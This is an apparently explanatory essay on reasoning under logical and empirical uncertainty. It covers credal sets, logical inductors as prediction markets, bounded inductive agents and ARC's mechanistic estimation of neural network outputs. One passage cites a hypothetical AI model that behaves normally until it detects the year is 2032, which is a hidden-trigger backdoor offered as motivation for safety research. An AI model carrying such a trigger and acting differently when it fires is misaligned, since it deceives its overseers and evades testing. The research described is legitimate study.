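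### Objections to credal sets

Critics most often object that worst-case agents are too cautious, as Aryal and colleagues' agent was in the mostly safe worlds. Appel and Kosoy partly answer this objection. If several hypotheses in the class are true, a learner with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. It can therefore take advantage of a benign environment if some hypothesis in the class describes what makes it benign.

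Caution can also leave the agent with no basis for choosing. If its set includes a world in which every action fails completely, all actions have the same worst case. Infra-Bayesians can avoid this by treating the hopeless world as a separate hypothesis with an ordinary prior weight. The hopeless world then adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. But someone must decide which uncertainties get prior weights, which go into a set, and what the set's bounds are. The bounds of 0.3 and 0.9 for the alloy need as much justification as a prior would.

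In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, one arm's chance of giving a reward could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the other's anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, while some Bayesian agents chose the first. Those Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme combination of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have favoured the second arm.

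A stranger problem is *dilation*, in which evidence widens a credal set whichever way it turns out. Suppose the assistant's credence that a fair coin landed heads is 0.5, and its credence that an unrelated batch is sound could be any value p from 0 to 1. The assistant then learns whether the two "match", meaning heads with a sound batch or tails with a flawed one. If they match, the probability of heads becomes p, and if they don't, it becomes 1 − p. Either way, the assistant's credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

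This matters if the assistant holds a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads and is offered 40 dollars for it after hearing the answer. The ticket was worth 50 dollars before, but its worst case is now 0, so an assistant that only conditionalises each distribution will sell. It would have done better to refuse to listen. The infra-Bayesian offset prevents this sale. If the answer is "match", keeping the ticket is worth 50p dollars from this branch plus 50(1 − p) from the other, which totals 50 whatever p is. Selling is worth 20 + 50(1 − p), which could be as little as 20. The assistant therefore keeps the ticket, although the probability of heads is as uncertain as before. Some defenders of credal sets see nothing wrong with the widening itself, since the answer has linked the coin to something unknown.

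Choosing an action with a credal set also requires a decision rule, and different rules can give different answers. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose the ticket on black pays 120 dollars and the ticket on red still pays 90. The expected value of black is between 0 and 80 dollars, and that of red is 30. The worst-case rule selects red. A rule that minimises the largest possible regret selects black, because choosing red could lose up to 50 dollars in expected value and choosing black at most 30. Levi, the philosopher who introduced the term "credal set", would allow either choice, since each is best under some distribution in the set. A defect of the regret rule is that adding a third ticket that nobody would choose can reverse its ranking of the first two.

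In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy judges a decision rule mainly by whether it leads to a rich and useful theory, and does not claim that axioms settle which rule is right. The worst-case rule has produced learning guarantees for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world. The paper also notes that infra-Bayesian choice is mathematically equivalent to maximising ordinary expected utility in a game against an opponent, "Murphy", who always picks the worst allowed distribution. A Bayesian may object that most of the world is not adversarial, and that an engineer who assumes it is will scrap many sound parts.

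## The view that logical uncertainty needs its own rules

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow, who studies how hard problems are for computers, imagines searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in *polynomial time*, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of those problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that nobody had settled whether P and NP are the same, though researchers generally think they differ. Their remaining doubt is logical because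 the definitions are complete and no observation is missing.

Someone can be confident that P differs from NP and still doubt that a proof is near. Fortnow firmly believes that they differ but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm and there are no good approaches. A week earlier, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) had written that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". OpenAI and Anthropic had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the problem. Many experts saw that version as a step towards the original, but it is not known whether the proof helps with it. Unlike the truth of P ≠ NP, the two forecasts depend partly on empirical matters, such as how much computing power the laboratories devote to the problem.

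The Riemann hypothesis was long the standard example of an unproved statement that most mathematicians believed. It states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on one line. Riemann called this "very probable" in 1859, and by 2004 computers had checked the first ten trillion zeros. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof produced with Anthropic's models. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that a dinner guest asked him the night before whether such a proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

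Coherence would have required Riemann to give his hypothesis a credence of 1 in 1859, because it already followed from the axioms. Yet calling it "very probable" still seems better than calling it "very improbable", and a theory of logical uncertainty should explain why. It should also explain how such credences go wrong. For example, Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n² steps, but in November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4, not 2.

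### Why no program can be coherent about arithmetic

Credal sets do not solve this problem, because every distribution in a credal set is coherent and so gives every theorem credence 1. More computing power doesn't solve it either. Suppose a program C always finishes and returns a credence for any sentence of arithmetic. The following argument, which uses the methods of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, shows that C's credences cannot be coherent.

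1. Write a program D that has access to its own code (a standard trick makes this possible) and can therefore write down the sentence "D outputs 1".
2. D runs C on that sentence. If C returns 0.5 or more, D outputs 0. Otherwise, D outputs 1.
3. D finishes because C does, and the axioms of arithmetic prove the result of any computation that finishes.
4. If D outputs 0, the axioms refute the sentence. Coherence requires a credence of 0, but C returned at least 0.5.
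5. If D outputs 1, the axioms prove the sentence. Coherence requires a credence of 1, but C returned less than 0.5.

The argument applies to any consistent theory that can describe computations, including Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It doesn't apply to a short list of sentences that a program can settle one by one, so the assistant could be coherent about its stress figure, but only by finishing the calculation.

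A program can still revise its credences over time and approach coherence in the limit, but that alone is a weak requirement. A program could start by giving every sentence a credence of 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's credence to 1 when it finds a proof. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but it would give the Riemann hypothesis a credence of 0 until it found a proof.

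Even in the limit, a program can't have every property one might want. In 1964 the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a generalisation, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", should become certain of it in the limit if it is true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) notes that no computable method can do this for all such generalisations and also be coherent in the limit. Some caution about generalisations is sensible anyway. The Mertens conjecture, another statement about whole numbers, had held for every number tested when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

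### Earlier proposals

In 2004 Gaifman proposed judging a reasoner only by the sentences it is considering and the logical relations it can establish with its limited resources. The assistant could then rationally give "the stress is under the limit" a credence of 0.9, even if its equations imply that the stress is over the limit, as long as it has not derived this. But the proposal would also permit a credence of 0.001, because it does not determine how much logical uncertainty a reasoner should have.

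Abram Demski's 2012 proposal does give specific numbers. It defines them using a random process that draws sentences, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept. The credence in a sentence is the chance that the finished collection includes it. These credences are coherent. No program can compute them exactly, but one can approach them by discarding collections as it finds contradictions in them. The approximations come with no useful guarantee at any particular stage, so a false sentence may keep a high credence until the program finds the contradiction.

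The *Benford test*, which Garrabrant and several collaborators introduced in 2015, concerns the credence a program should assign to a statement before it finds a proof. Among the powers of 3, the share whose first digit is 1 approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%, an instance of Benford's law. The test uses a much faster-growing sequence that begins with 27, about 7.6 trillion, and a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody can calculate the first digits of the later numbers, but if those digits have no pattern that a fast program can detect, a credence of about 0.301 that any one of them is 1 seems right. An algorithm passes the test if its credences approach that figure.

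The algorithm that passed looked for reference classes, which were sets of sentences picked out by short, fast programs. It checked how often the settled sentences in each set had turned out true and chose a credence that fitted those frequencies. But it had no general way of making credences in related sentences consistent with each other.

In 2016, Garrabrant, Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Nate Soares proposed *inductive coherence*, which addressed logical relations instead. Suppose a fast program lists pairs of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each pair is provably true. The sum of the two credences in a pair must approach 1 further down the list, even before anyone proves either sentence. An algorithm could satisfy this requirement and still fail the Benford test, for example by always giving 0.9 to "the first digit is 1" and 0.1 to its negation. At first nobody knew how to make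 one algorithm satisfy the requirement and pass the test.

### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues got both by imagining a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. The market has four parts.

- A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of proved sentences, one batch a day. It might publish on day n every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
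- The *market* sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on every day, and must buy or sell at that price.
- A *trader* is a program that receives the day's number and produces orders. The size of an order may depend on current and past prices but must change continuously with them, with no sudden jumps.
- A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything published so far true. It may contain contradictions that nobody has yet discovered.

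Each day, the trader's cash and shares have a value in every plausible world. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it risks no more than a fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its orders on day n is polynomial in n.

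Unlike de Finetti's standard, this one requires a logical inductor to withstand only efficient traders, which have limited computing time. The restriction matters because a bookmaker with unlimited computing power could work out every digit of pi and exploit any market that had not done the same. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that other limits would work too, and that weaker traders would give a less capable inductor that runs faster.

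They compare the deductive process to mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a curated database. Mathlib, the shared library for the proof-checking language Lean, is close to such a database. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the communities accepted Alpöge's 17 million lines of code within about a day. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. In the theory, a published sentence is certain, but in practice some doubt remains about software and hardware. This doubt is empirical, and it is tiny after so many independent checks.

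#### A trader who buys both sides

Suppose the market prices "the stress exceeds the limit" at $0.50 and its negation at $0.30. A trader who buys one share of each pays $0.80. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two claims is true, so the pair is already worth $1, whether or not anyone runs the calculation.

A trader can turn this into a continuous strategy by buying a number of shares of each sentence equal to the gap, which is 1 minus the sum of the two prices. With a gap of 0.2, the trader pays 0.16 for shares worth 0.20 and gains 0.04. If the prices sum to 1.2, the gap is −0.2, so the trader sells 0.2 shares of each, receives 0.24 against a debt of 0.20, and again gains 0.04. If the sum stays 0.2 above or below 1, the trader gains 4 dollars every 100 days with no risk. Because this would be exploitation, a logical inductor has to bring the sum towards 1.

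It has to do so fairly quickly. If the gap on day n is 1/n, this trader gains only about 1.64 dollars in total, which does not count as exploitation. But a trader that multiplies these orders by n buys a full share of each sentence and gains 1/n dollars a day. Its total gains grow without limit, though they take more than 12,000 days to reach 10 dollars.

The same strategy works on sentences that can never be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B by itself, and a share of A costs 0.20 dollars and a share of B costs 0.30. Ten shares of each cost 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process outputs "A or B", the twenty shares together are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

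#### A trader who bets on digits of pi

For digits of pi, a trader has to rely on frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the sentences "digit number A(n) of pi is a 7", where A grows extremely fast. Its first three values are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is so large that even the count of its digits is too long to write out. The sentences take far longer to check than to write.

Suppose the market keeps pricing these sentences at 0.15, though only a tenth of them are true. The trader sells one share, waits until the deductive process settles the sentence, and then sells a share in a current one. After 1,000 sales, it has received 150 dollars and paid out about 100. It has only one unsettled bet at a time, so it never has more than 85 cents at stake in an open position. Its losses during unlucky streaks are also limited, because the fraction of 7s approaches 10%. The trader therefore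 exploits the market. If the price stayed at 0.05, a trader could exploit the market by buying shares instead, so the price has to approach 0.10.

This argument assumes that the digits look random to every efficient trader. If a fast program could pick out positions where 7s were more common, a trader would buy shares in those sentences and push their prices up. Each price also eventually goes to 0 or 1, once the deductive process reaches the digit.

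### How the algorithm finds prices

The market must set prices that no trader can exploit, but the traders' orders depend on the prices. Suppose one trader orders 0.3 − p shares of a sentence at price p, where a negative number means a sale, and a bolder trader orders 2 × (0.6 − p). Their combined order is 1.5 − 3p, which is zero at a price of 0.5. At that price the first trader sells 0.2 shares and the second buys 0.2, so the market takes on no risk. The price is the average of the two traders' estimates, 0.3 and 0.6, with the bolder trader's counted twice.

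With many sentences, the algorithm looks for a *fixed point*, a list of prices that the following rule leaves unchanged: add the combined order for each sentence to its price, then replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists because the orders vary continuously with the prices. At a fixed point, the combined order for each sentence is zero, or the traders are buying at a price of 1, or they are selling at a price of 0. They can't gain in any of these cases, since a share is never worth more than 1 or less than 0.

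Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate why traders' orders must vary continuously with price, using a sentence that means "this sentence is true if and only if its price today is below 0.50". If traders could buy whenever the price was below 0.50 and sell otherwise, no price would balance their orders. A continuous trader has to change gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither. A logical inductor therefore prices such sentences close to 0.50.

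The full algorithm has to withstand infinitely many traders, so it introduces them gradually:

1. List all efficient traders and consider more of them each day.
2. Give copies of each trader budgets of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on, and shrink a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses beyond its budget in some plausible world.
3. Add up all the orders, giving later traders and larger budgets so little weight that their combined losses can never exceed a fixed sum.
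4. Search for prices close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain can then never exceed 1 dollar.

If any trader exploited the market, its gains would eventually outweigh the limited losses of all the others, and the combined trader would gain more than 1 dollar. Since that is impossible, no efficient trader exploits the market.

### What a logical inductor learns

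Every efficient way of spotting a persistent error in the prices corresponds to a trader who would profit from that error. Garrabrant and colleagues use this correspondence to prove many properties from the one criterion.

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, gaining 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, with a price of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute. This does not contradict the impossibility argument, because the inductor never reaches the limit and no program can compute how close a given price is to its final value.

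Logical inductors also *learn patterns ahead of proof*. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and the program takes longer and longer to run. If the inductor's credence in "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" stayed below 0.9, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, collect a dollar and repeat. The inductor's credence on day n therefore approaches 1, even if the run will not finish for another million days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

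But the axioms neither prove nor refute the general rule "the output is always 0, 1 or 2", and a logical inductor's credence in any such sentence stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit. The inductor can therefore have a credence close to 1 in each new instance without becoming certain of the rule, which is how it avoids the conflict with Gaifman's proposal.

*Calibration* is harder to guarantee. If the inductor repeatedly gives sentences in a sequence a credence near 0.8, the share of those that are true converges to about 80%, provided it converges at all. It may not. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single remote digit of pi determines whether a whole cluster is true. If the clusters alternate between true and false, the share of true sentences is 100% after the first cluster, 9% after the second, 91% after the third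 and 9% after the fourth. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should say 0.5 throughout, but would look badly calibrated at the end of every cluster. The guarantee is stronger if a fast program can check each answer before the next prediction is due. The average error then goes to zero.

Logical inductors also form accurate beliefs about themselves. A sentence can describe the market's own prices, because a known program computes them. The inductor learns what its current credences are and expects its future credences to be more accurate. It also comes to assign high credence to the consistency of its axioms. This is compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which only prevents a consistent theory like Peano arithmetic from proving its own consistency.

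The same market can handle inductive and empirical uncertainty. If we add a new symbol to the language for each future observation, with no axioms about these symbols, the prices of sentences about them act like a prior. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in the limit this prior does at least as well as Solomonoff's, up to a constant factor. A market that conditionalises on a new statement is also a logical inductor for the axioms with that statement added. The approach therefore keeps much of the Bayesian view without requiring the reasoner to know what each hypothesis implies before it starts.

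### No deadline for being right

None of these guarantees applies by a particular date. If someone replaces a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, the result is still a logical inductor, because the criterion allows any finite loss. Today's price for P ≠ NP could therefore be 0.99 or 0.01. The assistant needs a credence about one stress calculation this afternoon, and the theorems don't constrain what that credence should be.

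One could try to apply the idea behind the theorems by checking how similar statements have turned out, but a single conjecture belongs to many sequences of similar statements. A trader who always backed the statement "no fast algorithm exists" would have gained on VP ≠ VNP and on the lower bound for matrix multiplication. A trader who always bet that the best known algorithm could not be improved would have lost on the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. According to Aaronson, OpenAI proved in the same week in November 2026 that the transform needs fewer arithmetic steps than the standard method of the 1960s uses. Patrick, a commenter on Fortnow's post, draws a comparison with Kepler's conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. Someone centuries ago might have thought it hopeless to rule out every other arrangement, but mathematicians eventually proved the conjecture.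 A logical inductor would weigh all these traders by their records, but it would need far more cases than anyone has.

The algorithm is also much too slow to run. It searches by brute force through possible lists of prices. For 50 sentences with prices in whole cents, there are about 10^100 lists, and checking one could require considering all 2^50 (about 10^15) combinations of true and false sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A faster version would have to withstand fewer traders and so would miss more patterns.

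Defenders of logical induction can reply that Solomonoff induction is even less practical, since no computer can run it, yet it still clarified what good prediction is. The comparison is fair, but Solomonoff's bound limits total error in terms of the length of the true rule, while logical induction has no comparably usable bound on how long learning takes. Research on heuristic arguments, which estimate what a particular computation will do from its structure, deals more directly with single cases.

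A logical inductor is also limited because it is not an agent. It spreads its computation over every sentence that traders bet on and cannot concentrate on the ones that matter for a decision. It also has no rule for choosing an action.

### Bounded rational inductive agents

Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Each day, their agent faces a new choice, picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. A *hypothesis* is an efficient program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for it.

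A *bounded rational inductive agent* must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. It must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, by following the hypothesis's recommendation on some of the days when it promises more. The agent may keep ignoring the hypothesis on the other such days only if the total of actual rewards minus promised rewards in the tests falls without limit.

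Suppose that each day the agent can take either 8 cents or a ticket that pays 1 dollar if a remote digit of pi is 7. If it always takes the 8 cents, its estimate can't stay above 8 cents, so a hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents outbids it every day. The ticket pays 10 cents on average, so the hypothesis beats its promise by an average of a cent per test and its record rises. The agent then has no grounds for ignoring the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to about 9 cents or more. To do that without overestimating, it must take the ticket on at least about half the days, since an even mix of 8 and 10 cents averages 9. A hypothesis that promises 9.9 cents raises the required share to about 95%.

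Suppose another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.50. It falls short by 40 cents per test, so its record after 100 tests is about −40. The agent can ignore it most of the time and test it less and less often, so that it loses almost nothing on average from the tests.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has play money and bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder chooses the day's option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but every hypothesis gets a small regular allowance so that it can bid again. The agent never needs a probability for the digit of pi, although it learns to value the ticket as if it had one.

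The theory also covers situations in which other agents predict the agent's choice, because the agent does not have to treat its own decision as a fact it already knows. But the theory doesn't determine what happens when such agents meet. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of them playing the same game repeatedly can settle on a wide range of outcomes, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee by itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the agents can end up either cooperating or betraying each other.

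These guarantees also hold only in the long run, and here the learning itself can be dangerous. An agent that must test every persistent hypothesis will sometimes follow one that recommends installing an untested part. If the part breaks and the agent loses only a day's reward, the mistake hardly affects the average, but if the part destroys the machine, no later rewards can make up for the loss. The engineer would have to remove such options before the agent chose, which requires judging whether the part is safe, something the agent has not yet learned to do.

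## Estimating what a known computation will do without running it

The usual way to learn about a computation that is too long to finish is to run part of it. Suppose the engineer's assistant has a program that calculates the stress in the part under any pattern of loads, and needs the average over a billion patterns. It could run the program on 1,000 random patterns and average the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants to replace such sampling with a *mechanistic estimate*, derived from the structure of the program. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes sampling as inductive reasoning and mechanistic estimation as deductive. A high average in a sample suggests that something makes the stress high, but making a mechanistic estimate requires identifying the cause.

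ARC accepts that sampling is powerful. Random samples are usually representative, and the average of N independent runs has a typical error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. This is a theorem, so estimating an average by sampling doesn't rest on a rash assumption. Rare events are harder to estimate this way. A part that breaks under 0.3% of load patterns has about a 5% chance of surviving all 1,000 of the assistant's runs. Samples also reveal little about inputs unlike the ones tested. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of an AI model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

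Knowing a program's structure can make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose a program raises an alarm exactly when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The alarm has probability 10^−18, so measuring that by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows how the program works can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them.

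### The presumption of independence

That multiplication is correct only if the conditions are independent. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC pointed out that mathematicians often start by assuming independence without proof, then multiply the probabilities and revise the answer if someone finds a connection they overlooked.

A standard example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. An estimate of how many there are below a billion goes as follows:

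1. By the prime number theorem, about one number in ln n is prime near n, where ln is the natural logarithm.
2. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding this up over all n below a billion gives 2.59 million pairs.
3. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. This doubles the chance that neither is divisible by 2, from 1/4 to 1/2, and raises the estimate to 5.19 million.
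4. The chance that neither is divisible by 3 is 1/3, because n must leave a remainder of 2. Independence would have given 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The estimate therefore falls by a quarter, to 3.89 million.
5. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to 3,425,308.

The true count is 3,424,506, so the final estimate is off by about 0.02%. The mathematicians G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the corrected formula in 1923. The formula also predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, because the sum grows without limit. This is not a proof, because the argument still assumes that the primes have no further pattern that would affect the count.

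The first correction, which accounted for even numbers, made the estimate worse, moving it from 24% too low to 52% too high. A valid argument can therefore push an estimate away from the truth if it covers only part of the relevant structure.

### Prime factors below 2^30

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) uses another example from number theory to show how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. The task is to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and let S be the average of λ(i) over these numbers. The share is then (1 + S)/2.

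Suppose the assistant checks 100 numbers at random and finds 55 with an even number of factors and 45 with an odd number, so their λ values add up to 10. To estimate S, it must fill in a value for each number it hasn't checked, add up all the values and divide by 2^30.

| Method | Value given to each unchecked number | Estimate of S | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.1, the average of the sample | 10 / 100 = 0.1 | 55% |
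| Mechanistic | 0, because +1 and −1 seem equally likely | 10 / 2^30 ≈ 0.00000001 | 50.0000005% |

Sampling applies the average of the 100 sampled numbers, 0.1, to all 2^30 numbers, so the estimated total is 0.1 × 2^30 and the estimated average is 10/100. The mechanistic estimator uses evidence about only 100 numbers, and the others add nothing to its total. That total stays at 10, so its estimated average is 10/2^30.

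If the values of λ behave like fair coin flips, their total is typically about √(2^30), or 32,768, above or below zero, so S is about 0.00003 away from zero. The mechanistic estimate would be off by about that much, whereas an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by 0.1. But if nearly all numbers had an even number of factors, sampling would show this almost immediately, while the mechanistic estimate would stay near zero even after a million checks. Alignment Research Center researchers reply that such a strong pattern would have a reason, and that someone could give that reason to the estimator as advice.

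One easily found piece of advice is that λ(2i) is always −λ(i), because doubling a number adds one prime factor. An estimator given this advice should estimate λ(2i) as −1 instead of 0 once it has computed that λ(i) is +1. The values are therefore not strictly independent, and ARC assumes only that they are "subjectively" uncorrelated, meaning that a smart gambler with limited computing power would not change a bet on one value after learning another. A gambler who noticed the doubling rule would change some bets, so the example is a simplification.

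Extrapolating from these numbers can also mislead. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n of at least 2, the whole numbers from 1 to n with an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, never outnumber the rest. This holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one, which is below 2^30.

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles part of the question. The prime number theorem, proved in the 1890s, already implied that the average of λ over the first N numbers tends to 0. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the much stronger statement that, for every ε > 0, the total of λ over the first N numbers is at most a constant times N^(1/2 + ε). The total therefore grows hardly any faster than it would for coin flips, while earlier theorems could not rule out growth like N^0.99. This supports the mechanistic estimate for large N, but it gives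 no specific bound at 2^30 because the constant can be large.

It does not show that the values at different numbers are unrelated. ARC's essay, written before the proof, states that independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, but only the bound on the total does. The hypothesis is not known to imply Chowla's conjecture, that the values at neighbouring numbers are uncorrelated.

### What a good estimator must do

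Christiano and Neyman, with Jacob Hilton and other colleagues, tried to state general requirements in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). A *heuristic estimator* G takes a quantity Y and an argument π about it, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). They proposed that it should not be able to predict its own errors:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

An estimator that had read the argument about even numbers but still answered 2.59 million for twin primes would break this rule, because the argument implies that its answer is too low. The rule also covers arguments the estimator has not yet read, so its current answer should equal its best guess at what it will answer after reading them. A logical inductor has a similar property in the long run, but this rule applies to each estimate.

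An estimator that answered 0 to every question would satisfy the equation, because the equation requires only consistency, much as coherence does for credences. A useful estimator must also meet a standard of accuracy. One candidate is an average error of zero over a whole collection of problems, but this standard runs into obstacles even in two simple cases.

In 2025 ARC adopted sampling as the standard. Its *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that for every kind of computation, such as a neural network of a given design, there is an estimator of the average output with three properties:

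1. It takes about as long as N runs of the computation, for any N.
2. Its average squared error is no greater than the variance of one run divided by N, which is what N random samples would achieve.
3. It is mechanistic.

The estimator also receives an explanation of the computation's structure, at most about as long as the list of the computation's parameters. This explanation could simply state the average output, so the full principle gives the computation an extra input, a randomly chosen "context", and requires the estimator to be accurate on average across contexts. With very many contexts, the explanation is too short to list the answer for each.

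Alignment Research Center researchers defend the conjecture with the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal this gap. It is too large to be a coincidence, so the circuit must have some structure that explains it. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, and the explanation can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give an output of 1. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, because the estimator can check all 1,024 cases.

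If the estimator has time for only 512 of those cases, it should count the rest as 0.5 each. Its expected squared error is 512 × 0.25 / 1,024², or 0.00012, compared with 0.25 / 512, or 0.00049, for 512 random samples. The improvement is only a factor of four because the remaining cases have no pattern to exploit. The principle is therefore only that an estimator can match sampling in general, although ARC expects much larger gains on highly structured computations.

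The principle would have surprising consequences, such as making it possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), which are simple neural networks. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The weights are random but known, and the task is to estimate the network's average output over inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

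The method keeps track of *cumulants*, which are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian, such as lopsidedness or heavy tails, and are all zero for an exact Gaussian. For two variables,

E[XY] = κ(X) κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

where κ(X, Y) is the covariance. Presuming independence means setting this last term to zero. *Cumulant propagation* generalises this by tracking cumulants up to some order K and presuming that the others are negligible.

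A very small network shows the steps. It has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Two units in the first layer compute z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂, then apply ReLU to get h₁ and h₂. A unit in the second layer computes u = h₁ − h₂ and applies ReLU again. With K = 2, the estimate of its average output goes as follows:

1. Each z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.
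2. After ReLU, each h has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is still 0.
3. The difference u therefore has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682, or a standard deviation of 0.826.
4. The distribution of u is not Gaussian, since u is exactly 0 a quarter of the time. The method treats it as Gaussian anyway. For a Gaussian with mean 0, the average after ReLU is 0.399 times the standard deviation, which gives 0.329.

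The exact average is 0.282. All of the error comes from the last step, because the earlier steps are exact in this small case. The third cumulant of u is zero by symmetry, but including the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313. Width reduces the error much more, because sums of many independent terms are nearly Gaussian. If u combined 256 independent first-layer units instead of two, half of them with a minus sign, and had the same variance, the Gaussian estimate would be off by about 0.0001.

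In a full network, the matrix multiplications update the cumulants exactly, and the ReLU steps introduce the approximations. Wu and colleagues had to treat cumulants separately when the same unit appears in them more than once. The covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n in a network of width n, so approximations involving it improve with width. A unit's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink like this. Without the separate treatment, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

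The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) calls methods that alternate exact steps with simplifications *deduction–projection* estimators, because each round deduces the next state exactly and then projects it onto a simpler form. ARC has also used them to estimate, for example, what share of possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula.

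### Results on random networks

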